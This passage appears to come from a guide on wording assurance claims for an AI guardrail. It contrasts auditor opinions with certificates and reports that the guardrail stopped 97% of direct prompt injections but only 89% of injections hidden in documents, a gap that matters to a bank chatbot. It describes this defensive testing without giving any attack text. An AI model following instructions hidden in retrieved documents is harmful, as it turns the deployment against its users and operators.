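| Auditor's opinion | An auditor examined the evidence and concluded that the claim was accurate for this version on this date | That the claim is ambitious, that the guardrail beats one without an opinion, or that the claim still holds after an update |
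| Certificate | The certifier decided that this version met the standard, and can withdraw the certificate if that changes | That it blocks 90% of each kind of attack, that it did better than other certified products, or that it suits a particular chatbot |

The certificate is the easiest to use, but it doesn't show the guardrail's most important weakness, which is that it stopped only 89% of the injections hidden in documents. That could matter a great deal to a bank whose chatbot retrieves account terms. The guardrail would have failed if the standard's 90% threshold had applied to each kind of attack separately.

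Very little of this wording would fit in an advertisement, so the laboratory could write the short version itself and let the maker advertise only that: "Blocked 97% of direct and 89% of hidden prompt injections, and wrongly blocked 0.6% of harmless messages. Version 4.2, English, November 2026." Before publishing it, the laboratory could show it to a few buyers and ask whether the guardrail would stop a chatbot from giving investment advice. If several said yes, the laboratory should rewrite it.
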